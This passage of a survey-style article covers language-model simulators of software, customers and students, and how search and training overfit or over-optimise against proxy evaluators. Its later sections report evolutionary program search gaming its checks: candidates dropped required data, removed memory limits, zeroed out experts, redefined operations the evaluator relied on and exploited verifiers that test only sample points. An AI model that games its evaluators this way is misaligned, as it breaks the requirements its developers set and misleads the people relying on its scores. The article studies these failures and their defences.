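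In the test most relevant to automated search, Holt and colleagues scored 400 combinations of extra hospital beds and lockdown start dates to choose a policy. G-Sim's best policy added 2,500 beds and started the lockdown on day 15, while the true best policy added the same number of beds and started on day 10. They list costs of 32,703 and 29,274, respectively, and call the two policies nearly identical.

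The 12% gap understates the difference because both totals include 25,000 for the beds and 400 for the lockdown. The remaining 7,303 and 3,874 are for patients beyond the hospital's capacity. The paper doesn't make clear whether both totals come from the original simulator, but if they do, G-Sim's policy would leave nearly twice as many patients without a bed. It may still be a good choice out of 400 options, but those five days would matter to a hospital.

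### Refining a simulator until its metrics match

Cheng and colleagues propose supporting automated search in computer systems with small simulators, each including only the behaviour relevant to one problem. For example, a simulator for scheduling work on a processor could leave out most of the operating system. A search tool such as OpenEvolve would then revise the simulator's code until measures like latency and throughput matched the real system's. Researchers could reuse these simulators on related problems, which would spread the effort of building them.

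Cheng and colleagues propose this for future work and report no experiment on it. G-Sim also revises a simulator's code until the output matches recorded data, but its targets were other simulators rather than a running system. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) find that researchers have well-established ways to check whether a generated environment works correctly, but have done much less work on measuring its fidelity.

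Matching recorded metrics is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't guarantee that the simulator will rank new designs correctly. Let $f(x)$ be the real result of design $x$ and $e(x)$ the simulator's error on it. The simulator is certain to put designs $a$ and $b$ in the right order if

$$|e(a)-e(b)| < |f(a)-f(b)|.$$

A simulator that underestimates every latency by 20 milliseconds never matches the real metric, but it ranks all designs correctly because the errors cancel when two designs are compared. The shop's simulator matches the real cost of the manager's usual orders exactly, but it ranks orders of 60 and 120 units incorrectly. Its errors on the two differ by $21.50 a day, which is more than the $20 difference in their real costs.

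Errors can also cancel within a single metric. Suppose requests to a web service take 100 milliseconds on average, with 30 spent on network delay and 70 waiting in a queue. A simulator that swaps these two numbers still gets the total right.

| Design | Real latency | Simulated latency |
|---|---|---|
| Current system | 30 + 70 = 100 ms | 70 + 30 = 100 ms |
| Halves the queueing time | 30 + 35 = 65 ms | 70 + 15 = 85 ms |
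| Halves the network delay | 15 + 70 = 85 ms | 35 + 30 = 65 ms |

A search that used this simulator would pick the wrong design. Measuring the two delays separately would reveal the mistake, and Holt and colleagues likewise recommend more detailed checks when several structures fit the same data. But they point out that two structures can sometimes produce identical data, and then no number of recordings of the same kind can show which is right.

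Cheng and colleagues note that how accurate a simulator must be depends on the designs the search will explore as well as on the system itself. It therefore makes sense to include some unusual designs in the recordings and hold others back to test the simulator's ranking. In the shop, another thousand days of 40-unit orders would add nothing, while a single trial order of 120 units would reveal the storeroom's limit and waste $120 of stock.

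## Models acting as the simulated environment or the simulated person

A language model can also run a simulation itself, without writing a program first. It reads what has happened so far and the latest action, then generates the response. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from airline customer service. An AI agent asks the airline's database for a customer's details, but no database exists, so a second model makes up the reply. This model reads the conversation, the airline's policy, a description of the available tools and a sample conversation, then generates a customer record with an email address, a date of birth, a credit card and a booking number.

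Setting up a language model as a simulator takes a prompt and some examples rather than weeks of programming, and the model can respond to requests that no programmer anticipated. The same method can simulate a website, a command line, a customer or a student. However, every response needs a model call, and nothing ensures that a response is consistent with earlier ones.

Some of these simulators generate the whole next state, while others generate only what changed. Li, Wang and colleagues find that the choice mostly depends on the size of the state. In a text game, the whole state may fit in a few sentences. A web page can run to thousands of words, and a click typically changes only a few items on it.

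### Why errors build up

Suppose a customer has a $100 travel voucher and the agent spends $40 of it in the third turn. If the agent asks for the balance in the twelfth turn, a program would look up the stored figure, $60, but a language model has to find the purchase in the transcript and subtract it. If the model answers $100, that answer becomes part of the transcript, and the agent may spend the same $40 again. Later responses can then be wrong because they agree with that answer.

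If each step is correct with probability $p$ and errors are independent, the chance of getting through $T$ steps without an error is $p^T$. At 99% accuracy, that is 82% for 20 steps and 61% for 50. At 95%, it is 36% for 20 steps and 8% for 50. Real simulations won't follow this formula exactly, because some errors concern details that never come up again, while others, such as a wrong balance, can cause several more.

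Li, Wang and colleagues report accuracy of around 99% per step for models fine-tuned on structured text worlds such as ALFWorld, a simulated household. But they collected 40,000 to 70,000 recorded runs of each world for training, so they already had a working version of what they were simulating.

### How accurate is a single step?

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had not been specially trained as simulators. The researchers started with 191 small software environments written in Python, such as a fund management system and a login service. An agent used the tools in each environment, and the researchers recorded the state before and after every tool call. They selected 400 of these calls, from 167 environments.

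For each tool call, a model receives the complete state, the call and the tool's source code. It has to return the tool's visible reply and a list of changes to the state. The researchers count each of these as correct only if it exactly matches what the real program did. Every call starts from the true state, so mistakes can't carry over to the next.

They tested seven models with extended reasoning turned off: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5. In each group of calls that left the state unchanged, the models kept it correct in 97.5% to 100% of cases. When a call changed the state, the models got the new state right in only 10% to 23% of cases.

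The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the seven models by the number of changes a call makes. The last column comes from a second set of 1,300 calls, with 100 for each number of changes from 0 to 12. Its bottom row averages the paper's separate results for 7 to 12 changes.

| Changes to the state | Correct state, original 400 calls | Correct state, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
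| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7–12 | 4–28% | 1–9% |

Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as updates get larger, because some large updates are repetitive. Nearly every model correctly handled blocking ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar, which makes ten changes that all follow one pattern. Every model failed on checking a one-time password, which makes only five changes, all of them different.

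Exact matching makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. In the password example, one of the five changes records the time of the check. Qwen3.5 identified all five changes but got the time wrong by 34 seconds. Nobody could have predicted the exact time, and the error would rarely matter to an agent. For the six models with published figures, 23% to 28% of failures on calls with three or more changes involve a value of this kind. Even if all of those failures counted as correct, GPT-5.4 would still be wrong on about 58% of these calls, down from 81%.

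Other errors are harder to excuse. One call added three wildlife observations to a database, and the real program accepted them. Four models rejected them for reasons that don't appear in the code. DeepSeek-V3.2 treated the observations as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. The other three treated valid latitudes, such as 38.75, as invalid. In another case, the state listed a task as "in progress", but DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to complete it on the grounds that it was "already completed". The models seem to have relied on how such software usually works instead of the code and data they were given.

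The models also tended to miss side effects, such as the log entry added when someone returns a piece of equipment. When a call made three or more changes, including creating a new item, and a model got the state wrong, the model left out the new item in 68% to 79% of cases.

#### Correct replies that hide a wrong state

An agent normally sees only the reply, so it can't detect an error in the hidden state until the error affects a later reply. Liu, Hui and colleagues report that, for four of the models, 50% to 64% of failures on calls with three or more changes came with an exactly correct reply. The paper's tables imply a higher share. On the 250 such calls, GLM-5 gave 198 correct replies but only 42 correct states, so at least 156 of its 208 failures (75%) came with a correct reply. The same calculation gives minimums of 61% to 69% for DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

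Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 had fewer of these hidden errors, but mostly because they often left out the formatting around a reply, so the reply failed the exact match. The researchers suggest that these two models could be safer as simulators because their errors are easier to see. This seems doubtful, since the formatting was also missing from many replies where the state was correct, and in actual use there would be no correct reply to compare against.

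#### Reasoning and specialised training

Extended reasoning made little difference except for DeepSeek-V3.2, which went from getting 10% of state-changing calls right to 19%. No other model gained more than 2.4 percentage points. With extended reasoning on, the models got 19% to 25% of these calls right.

The researchers also fine-tuned a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on 6,230 calls from other environments. It got about 27% of the state-changing calls right, more than any of the seven larger models, but only 2% of those with exactly five changes. When they used it in a system that generates new environments, 204 environments passed the quality filter instead of 191. They acknowledge that this test is partly circular, because the filter resembles the model's training data.

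#### The case without code

Anyone who has a tool's source code can run the tool itself, so EnvSimBench covers the case where a model simulator is least necessary. A developer is more likely to want one when the code isn't available, for example to imitate another company's booking system. The model would then have less information and would probably make more mistakes, but the developer would have no reference program to check it against. Liu, Hui and colleagues say that environments with unstated rules need separate validation.

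A simulation may not need to be fully accurate for some purposes. For example, an agent that practises on a simulated airline may learn skills that work at a real one, even if the simulation sometimes shows the wrong voucher balance.

### Training agents in simulated environments

Li, Inan and colleagues tested this with OfficeBench, a benchmark of tasks in applications such as Word, Excel, calendars and email. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated examples of office work, then trained it further by reinforcement learning, either in the real OfficeBench software or with OpenAI's o4-mini simulating the software. In the simulated version, o4-mini also decided whether the model being trained had completed the task. They trained on tasks that used one application and tested on tasks that used two or three.

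| Training | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated examples only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning in the real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning in the simulation | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Training in the simulation worked at least as well as training in the real software. The simulation's advantage may be due to chance, because most of the published percentages are consistent with test sets of only about 50 tasks each, which would make the gaps two or three tasks.

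One example suggests that the simulator may have helped because its error messages were more informative than the real software's. When an action failed, the real software gave a short, fixed error message. The simulator gave the specific reason, that a meeting would overlap with a lunch break, and the agent corrected its plan.

The researchers also had GPT-5 and o4-mini write 90,000 simulated customer-service conversations. Training on these raised Qwen3-8B's average score on tau2-bench, the airline and retail benchmark, from 23.8% to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning in a simulated environment raised it further, to 51.0%. Training instead on the roughly 5,000 original conversations used as starting examples raised it only to 35.7%. With equal numbers of examples, training on simulated ones worked about as well as training on original ones on two groups of benchmarks, and better on tau2-bench.

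Some of this gain probably comes from imitating stronger models, since GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote both sides of the conversations. The test is also partly simulated, because GPT-4.1 plays the customers in tau2-bench.

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) describes DreamGym, a simulator that uses step-by-step reasoning to predict the result of an action. It starts with recorded interactions from the real environment, adds new ones during training and creates tasks that challenge the agent. The paper reports results more than 30% better than any alternative tested on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites where reinforcement learning is hard to run. In environments where ordinary reinforcement learning is possible but resource-intensive, training in DreamGym matched its results using only simulated interactions.

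Later projects have collected much more real data for their simulators. Li, Wang and colleagues report that the developers of WebWorld gathered 1.06 million records of real web browsing. A simulator can let an agent practise without using live websites, but building it still requires data from them.

These results are consistent with EnvSimBench. Over thousands of training interactions, an agent can learn a useful habit, such as checking the policy before changing a booking, even if the simulator makes many small mistakes. The developers can then test the trained agent in the real environment. But if they use the simulator to choose between two agents, a mistake that favours one of them may change which one they pick.

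### Simulated customers

Benchmarks such as tau2-bench need someone to play the customer, and hiring people for every conversation would be slow and expensive. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) tested how well models can replace people in this role. In the study, 451 people recruited online and 31 simulators played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. The people and simulators followed the same instructions and dealt with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

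The simulators were usually too polite and too forgiving, and they rarely complained when something went wrong. They also gave the agent most of the details at the start, whereas a real person might say only that they need help with a return. The table compares people with GPT-4o, an older model that many benchmarks have used.

| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
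| contain polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers combined many such comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, if $M$ is the simulator's rate and $H$ is the human rate, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness. The index averages the scores for four groups of behaviours with two other measures: how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people, and how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

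The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with human customers. Most general-purpose simulators were easier customers and gave it a higher success rate, up to 77.8%. Four models fine-tuned to behave like users or characters gave success rates below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism.

Easy customers can also distort comparisons between agents. If one agent is good at asking for missing information and another isn't, they would do equally well with a customer who volunteers everything, so the benchmark would miss a difference that matters to real customers. The study's main experiment used only one agent, so it doesn't show how often simulators rank agents in the wrong order.

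More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except within OpenAI's GPT series. When the researchers used a prompt based on their findings to make GPT-5-mini act more like a person, some behaviours became more human, but its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They note that this was a small first attempt.

#### Ratings from simulated customers

A simulated customer may also rate the agent after the conversation. GPT-5.1 gave much higher ratings than people did for how human the agent seemed and for willingness to use it again, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

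Participants also disagreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final state of the database. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. This seems to conflict with Im's results on tau2-bench, where the benchmark's scoring agreed with human annotators on 82% of episodes. One likely reason is that Im's annotators judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly, while these participants judged it as customers, who may be happy with a cancellation that the rules forbid. The benchmark in this study is also older and contains known errors that tau2-bench was meant to fix.

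Human ratings are therefore the right standard for customer satisfaction but a weak one for whether the agent followed the rules. The participants were also playing a role and had no money at stake. Most were English speakers in the United States, and the researchers warn that other customers may behave differently.

### Simulators matched to particular users

Simulators do better when developers give them information about the people they represent. *SimulatorArena* (2025) uses 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing to compare simulators with people. The best simulators received profiles of a user's background and writing style. Their ratings of AI assistants had a Spearman correlation of about 0.7 with human judgments on both tasks. That is probably good enough for a first comparison of assistants, but the simulators could easily rank two similar ones in the wrong order.

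Another option is to train the simulator on records of real behaviour. *PARASTUDENT* (Niousha, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) does this for students in an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. The students could submit code repeatedly, and an AI tutor gave them advice after each failed attempt. The researchers trained small models on 6,911 submissions from one semester to predict a student's next attempt, then tested them on students from a different semester.

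Prompting a strong model to act like a student worked badly. The researchers measured the share of automated tests that each submission passed and compared the distributions for simulated and real students. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distributions were about 0.59 apart for GPT-5, presumably because it fixed mistakes that students would have left in, and about 0.08 apart for the trained models.

They also tested whether the simulator could predict which students would apply the tutor's advice successfully. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a random student from the more successful half gets a higher predicted score than a random student from the less successful half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The best trained model reached 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 for prompted models. GPT-4.1 judged whether students had applied the advice, so these figures also depend on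 its accuracy.

This promising result doesn't yet show that the simulator can evaluate a new tutor. Both semesters used the same tutor, and students might react differently to a tutor that gives longer explanations or more direct hints. The four fine-tuned simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study did badly on customer service, so training on human conversations or role-play doesn't guarantee realism in a new setting.

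### Simulated survey respondents

A researcher simulating a survey usually wants the right distribution of answers across a population, not a realistic conversation with one person. Suppose a population has two equal-sized groups, and 60% of the first and 40% of the second support a policy. If a model gives every simulated person the most likely answer for their group, everyone in the first group will support the policy and nobody in the second will. Overall support will still be 50%, which is correct, but the gap between the groups will be 100 percentage points instead of 20.

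Checking the overall result would miss this error, so researchers need to compare the answers within each group and the differences between groups, and test how rewording a question changes the answers. Better general models may not fix these problems. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 study of survey design by Tjuatja and colleagues as further evidence that better assistants are not necessarily better simulators of people.

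### When to accept a simulator's verdict

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose five levels of evidence for deciding whether to trust a generative simulator's verdict. They wrote mainly about models that generate traffic video to test self-driving cars, but intend the proposal to apply to other robots too. It draws on existing methods for approving conventional simulators in safety-critical engineering. Each level requires all the ones below it. The last column is an invented example of applying the levels to a simulated customer.

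| Level | What the developer must show | Example for a simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The output looks realistic and stays coherent | The messages read like a customer's |
| L1: action-robust | Different actions lead to different results | The customer reacts differently to a refund and a refusal |
| L2: envelope-declared | The simulator is valid within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and it refuses to give verdicts outside them | It covers retail chats of up to 15 turns and rejects a medical enquiry |
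| L3: failure-attributable | Developers can tell whether the simulator or the system under test caused a failure | They can tell whether the agent gave the wrong price or the customer misremembered it |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Simulated results correlate with real ones within the stated conditions | Agents that do better with simulated customers also do better with real ones |

L0 and L1 don't justify trusting any verdict. Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with better-looking video was worse at following the driving commands. EnvSimBench shows a similar gap in text, where a model can give a perfect reply while getting the state wrong.

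Measuring whether simulated results predict real ones (L4) is not enough on its own, because a correlation measured under ordinary conditions is weak evidence of how the simulator performs under unusual conditions, and a search may produce unusual candidates. For example, if the shop simulator from the previous section met L2, it would not score an order of 120 units.

L2 is difficult for a generative model to meet because the model's limits depend on its training data, whereas an engineer can state the conditions that a conventional simulator covers. Driving records contain many examples of ordinary steering and few of a car swerving towards a barrier, so the model may be least accurate for the actions a safety test needs. Oefinger and colleagues say that there is not yet a general method, for use across different kinds of robot, to define these limits and detect when a simulation has crossed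 them.

L3 is easier to meet if developers can inspect the simulated state. If the simulator is a program, they can print the voucher balance at every step. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 163 generative world models, many of which produce video, and found that only six let users query object states or physical properties while the simulation was running. With the others, a developer who sees a simulated car fail to stop may not be able to tell whether the simulator had the wrong speed or the driving system braked too late.

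The five levels are a proposal rather than a tested standard. Oefinger and colleagues have applied only L0, L1 and part of L2, and they haven't shown that the levels are in the right order or that meeting all of them is sufficient. Requiring realistic output first could also exclude a crude simulator that ranks candidates correctly.

For simulated customers, Zhou and colleagues recommend a simpler version of the L4 test. Developers can compare many agents using simulators, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject area and includes both easy and hard cases. They should report whether the agents rank in the same order both times.

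## What happens when search or training optimises against the evaluator

Testing a judge or simulator on a sample shows how accurate it is for candidates like those in the sample. A search then generates many more candidates and keeps the ones with the highest scores. Some of these score well because they are good, and others because the evaluator overrates them. The winners' scores therefore contain larger errors than the sample's scores did, and most of those errors are overestimates.

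### Why the winner is worse than its score

Suppose true quality and proxy score follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7, both measured in standard deviations from the average. A candidate with a proxy score of $s$ has an expected true quality of $0.7s$. The highest-scoring of 100 random candidates has an expected proxy score of 2.51, so its expected true quality is about 1.76. Selecting with a perfect evaluator would give an expected true quality of 2.51.

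The evaluator is also much worse at comparing the top-scoring candidates with each other, which is how a search spends much of its time. The correlation between proxy score and quality is only 0.37 among the top 10% by proxy score, and 0.29 among the top 1%. These candidates' scores are close together, so errors account for more of the differences between them.

Some errors are noise that changes from run to run. Cheng and colleagues used a network simulation in which traffic started at slightly random times, so the same program could get different scores. They recommend scoring each candidate several times and taking the median.

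If errors are normally distributed, selecting from more candidates always helps, but with diminishing returns. The top-scoring candidate of 100 would have an expected true quality of 1.76, and the top-scoring candidate of 10,000 would have 2.70.

### Large, rare errors

Suppose the evaluator also has a bug that gives one candidate in 1,000 an extremely high score, regardless of its true quality. If these candidates are of average quality overall, the expected quality of the winner changes as follows.

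| Candidates scored | Perfect evaluator | Correlation of 0.7, no bug | Chance that the winner triggered the bug | Correlation of 0.7, with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 1% | 1.07 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 10% | 1.59 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 63% | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.70 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The true quality of the highest-scoring candidate peaks when the search covers somewhere between 100 and 200 candidates. By 10,000, the highest-scoring candidate is no better than one picked at random. If the candidates that trigger the bug were two standard deviations worse than average, the highest-scoring of 10,000 would be too.

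The usual tests of an evaluator would probably miss the bug. A random sample of 100 candidates has a 90% chance of containing none that trigger it. Even if someone measured every candidate and the bug gave scores 10 standard deviations above average, the correlation would fall only from 0.70 to 0.67.

An evolutionary search can make the problem worse than it is under random sampling, where each new candidate has the same small chance of triggering the bug. Once a candidate triggers it, the search favours that candidate as a parent, and its children may inherit the code responsible.

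### Over-optimisation in training

Training against a proxy can produce the same rise and fall. Measuring it takes a great many human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. The model was a reward model, a language model trained to score responses. The experiment worked like this:

1. A fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters chose the better response in each of 100,000 pairs.
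2. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these choices.
3. They optimised a language model's responses against a proxy. One method, best-of-n, generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other, reinforcement learning, changes the language model itself.
4. The gold model scored the results.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.6 for 100 responses and 10 for 60,000. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gold score follows

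$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data. The first term is the initial gain and the second is the loss from over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

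The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. But divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. If the curve peaked at 150 responses, it would return to zero at about 26 million, far more than the researchers tested.

It is much easier to go too far in training than in search. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at $e \approx 2.7$ times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues found that divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so distance, its square root, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Training for about 2.7 times as many steps as the best stopping point would therefore erase the whole gain. The proxy score would keep rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would have no warning.

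Larger proxies and more data reduced over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also show that independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in true quality, because true quality would then always rise with the proxy score. Either the errors had some other distribution, as in the example of the bug, or something else caused the fall.

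The pattern also appears when models are trained directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to human-written ones. The formula from reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests a preference for long answers was not the only cause.

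#### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence allowed, the gain in gold score was roughly proportional to

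$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The theory behind this formula treats the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses and gives no information about any others. The expected gain is therefore at most the gain from picking the best of $2M$ random responses, and this limit grows with the square root of $\log M$. Once $K$ is about as large as $\log M$, the data can't support any further gain.

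More data raises this limit very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the limit by only 41%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. It describes how much a developer can gain, but not how far quality falls if training continues too long.

These three studies use a model's preferences in place of human ones, and none of them trains against an LLM judge with a rubric. A prompted judge isn't trained on a fixed number of comparisons, so developers can't use the formula from Aouad and colleagues to work out how long it is safe to train against one. They could find out by having people, or a judge not used in training, score the model at intervals. But a second judge may share the first one's preferences for length or style, in which case both scores could keep rising while quality falls.

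### A protein search that moved beyond its data

An evaluator can also fail without any bug when the search moves to candidates unlike those it was fitted to, a problem called distribution shift. Liu and colleagues, who developed Janus, demonstrate this with green fluorescent protein, using existing measurements of how brightly its variants glow. They trained a proxy on sequences close to the natural one, then used it without changing it to guide a search over a wider range of sequences.

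As the search moved away from the training examples, the proxy scores of the selected sequences rose to about 5.6, while their measured fluorescence, which the search was meant to increase, fell to about 2.9. This is likely because a model fitted to small changes may add up their apparent benefits, even though many changes at once can stop a protein from folding properly.

This is one example, so it doesn't show how often proxies fail this way. But more tests near the natural sequence would not have revealed the problem, because the proxy could be accurate there and still be wrong about the sequences the search selected.

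### Programs that exploit their evaluators

Program search often exploits the omission of a requirement that seemed too obvious to write down. Cheng and colleagues used a search tool to design a program that shares work among the processors running a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, some busier than others. The program decides how many copies of each expert to make and which processor gets each copy. The evaluator scored the program on how evenly it spread the work and how quickly it ran.

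One candidate achieved a high balance score by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, which made the work much easier to spread evenly. The researchers then added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy.

Similar problems appeared in other tasks. A program for sending data between cloud providers cut the apparent cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data. Another, which assigned models to processors, removed the memory limit it was supposed to respect. Some candidates in a third task skipped a stage of the evaluation and still got high scores.

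Mathematical problems have exact definitions, but the code that checks solutions may be only approximate. Georgiev and colleagues call exploits of this gap a "cheating phenomenon". Some exploits arose because verifiers checked only a limited number of points when a condition had to hold at infinitely many, such as a function being positive everywhere. For example, $\cos(20\pi x)$ equals 1 at every multiple of 0.1 but falls to −1 halfway between them. A verifier that checked only those multiples would accept the function as positive.

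A function chosen at random is unlikely to satisfy the condition at every checked point and break it everywhere in between. A search is more likely to find such a function if breaking the condition allows a better score. Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit unreliable answers when the evaluation relied on small, cheap LLMs.

Protecting the evaluator's code doesn't rule out exploits. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes a program that redefined a basic operation the function used. The study followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and calls such exploits a frequent failure.

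If one of the LLM's edits drops a constraint by mistake and the score goes up, selection will keep the edit, even if the LLM wasn't looking for a loophole.

### Gains that disappear on new test cases

A program can also fit the test cases used in the search, even if the scoring rule is correct. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, using AtCoder contest problems that award a score instead of a pass or fail. Four search frameworks worked with public scores, and the researchers then rescored the best programs on the contest's private tests.

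Of the 30 runs that could be scored, 9 improved on both the public and private tests, 9 improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones, and the other 12 showed no change on the private tests. Six of the nine declines were small, at most 69 points on AtCoder's performance rating. The other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points.

The public score gave little indication of whether the private score would rise or fall. On one problem, two frameworks both improved their public scores, but OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. This difference may be weak evidence about the frameworks, because each result comes from a single search. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the choice of problem predicted overfitting better than the choice of framework did.

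Changes to numerical constants were the most common type of edit in their data. These changes may contribute to overfitting, since one can often tune a constant to suit a few test cases without improving the method, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

### Held-out tests

Private tests are a good defence against overfitting and are easy to set up when more test cases are available. In one of Cheng and colleagues' scheduling tasks, the search received feedback on 30% of the recorded workloads, and the researchers reported final results on the full set. Varied test cases also help. When the researchers evaluated programs on only one pattern of computer availability, the programs did worse on other workloads.

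Giving the search less information can also reduce overfitting. Cheng and colleagues compared three levels of feedback on the same task. The search reduced costs by 7.7% when it received only the overall cost, by 10.2% when it received a detailed breakdown of every workload, and by 13.0% when it received only the five worst cases.

A held-out test loses its value if developers keep using it to choose between programs, because it becomes part of the selection. It also won't catch a mistake it shares with the original evaluator. The program that ignored 97% of the experts would probably have scored just as well for balance on new workloads, because the score had the same gap on every workload. To catch that program, the test would have to measure something different, such as the quality of the model's answers.

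### Restricted edits

Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent and harder to spot when the LLM could rewrite a whole file than when it could change only marked sections. The memory limit and missing data examples both came from full rewrites. If the limit had been outside the editable section, the program could not have removed it.

This defence works well, but only for rules that the developer has written and can place out of reach. If no rule requires every expert to have a copy, a program that controls how many copies each expert gets could still give most experts none, using only the code it is supposed to change.

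Small edits also narrow the search. In Pelleriti and colleagues' data on one contest problem, 20% of the lines a model changed through small edits were earlier lines with different numbers, compared with 2% when the same model rewrote whole programs. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs new structures.

A limit on the number of changed lines has been compared to a KL penalty, which discourages a model in training from moving far from its starting point. Results from Gao and colleagues suggest that such a penalty has limited value. In their experiments, it worked like stopping early, and models that had moved equally far had about the same gold score with or without it. A limit on changed lines can keep a search from going past the point where the gold score peaks, but it doesn't raise the peak. Gao and colleagues warn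 that their finding may depend on their training settings.

### Several signals

Combining evaluators helps if they make different mistakes. In the normal example, averaging two evaluators with independent errors raises the correlation with true quality from 0.70 to 0.81, and the expected quality of the top-scoring candidate out of 100 from 1.76 to 2.03. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the expected quality rises only to 1.78. Two prompts for the same judge are likely to have errors that are closer to this highly correlated case.

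Cheng and colleagues recommend measuring correctness, efficiency and robustness together, and including tests designed to expose cheating. If these scores are combined in a weighted average, a program can make up for breaking a requirement by scoring very well on something else. A strict pass-or-fail rule prevents this, but it gives no partial credit to programs that come close.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes a mathematician who wanted to slice every edge in a geometric problem with as few hyperplanes as possible. Partial credit for slicing most of the edges would guide the search, but the mathematician pointed out that a solution that slices 99% of them can be very different from one that slices them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search pass through imperfect solutions while still favouring complete ones.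 Another participant asked for the best score with no violations, which is a sensible rule for choosing the final result even if the search uses penalties.

### Updating the evaluator during the search

A fixed proxy caused the protein failure, so an obvious remedy is to measure some candidates during the search and refit the proxy to the results. Janus does this. It also allows only candidates with a real evaluation to become parents, so an exploit of its proxies can't spread through the population.

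The benefit of updating alone is harder to judge. Liu and colleagues mainly compare Janus with a search that uses no proxies, so the savings also depend on having proxies at all.

Measurements made during a search may be more useful than the same number made beforehand. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derive assumes that comparisons are chosen without any knowledge of the responses' quality. A search can instead measure the candidates it is about to rely on, which are the ones the proxy is most likely to have overrated. But the resulting data mostly cover candidates the proxy already rated highly, so they provide little evidence about good candidates that it wrongly rejected.

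### Adding constraints after failures

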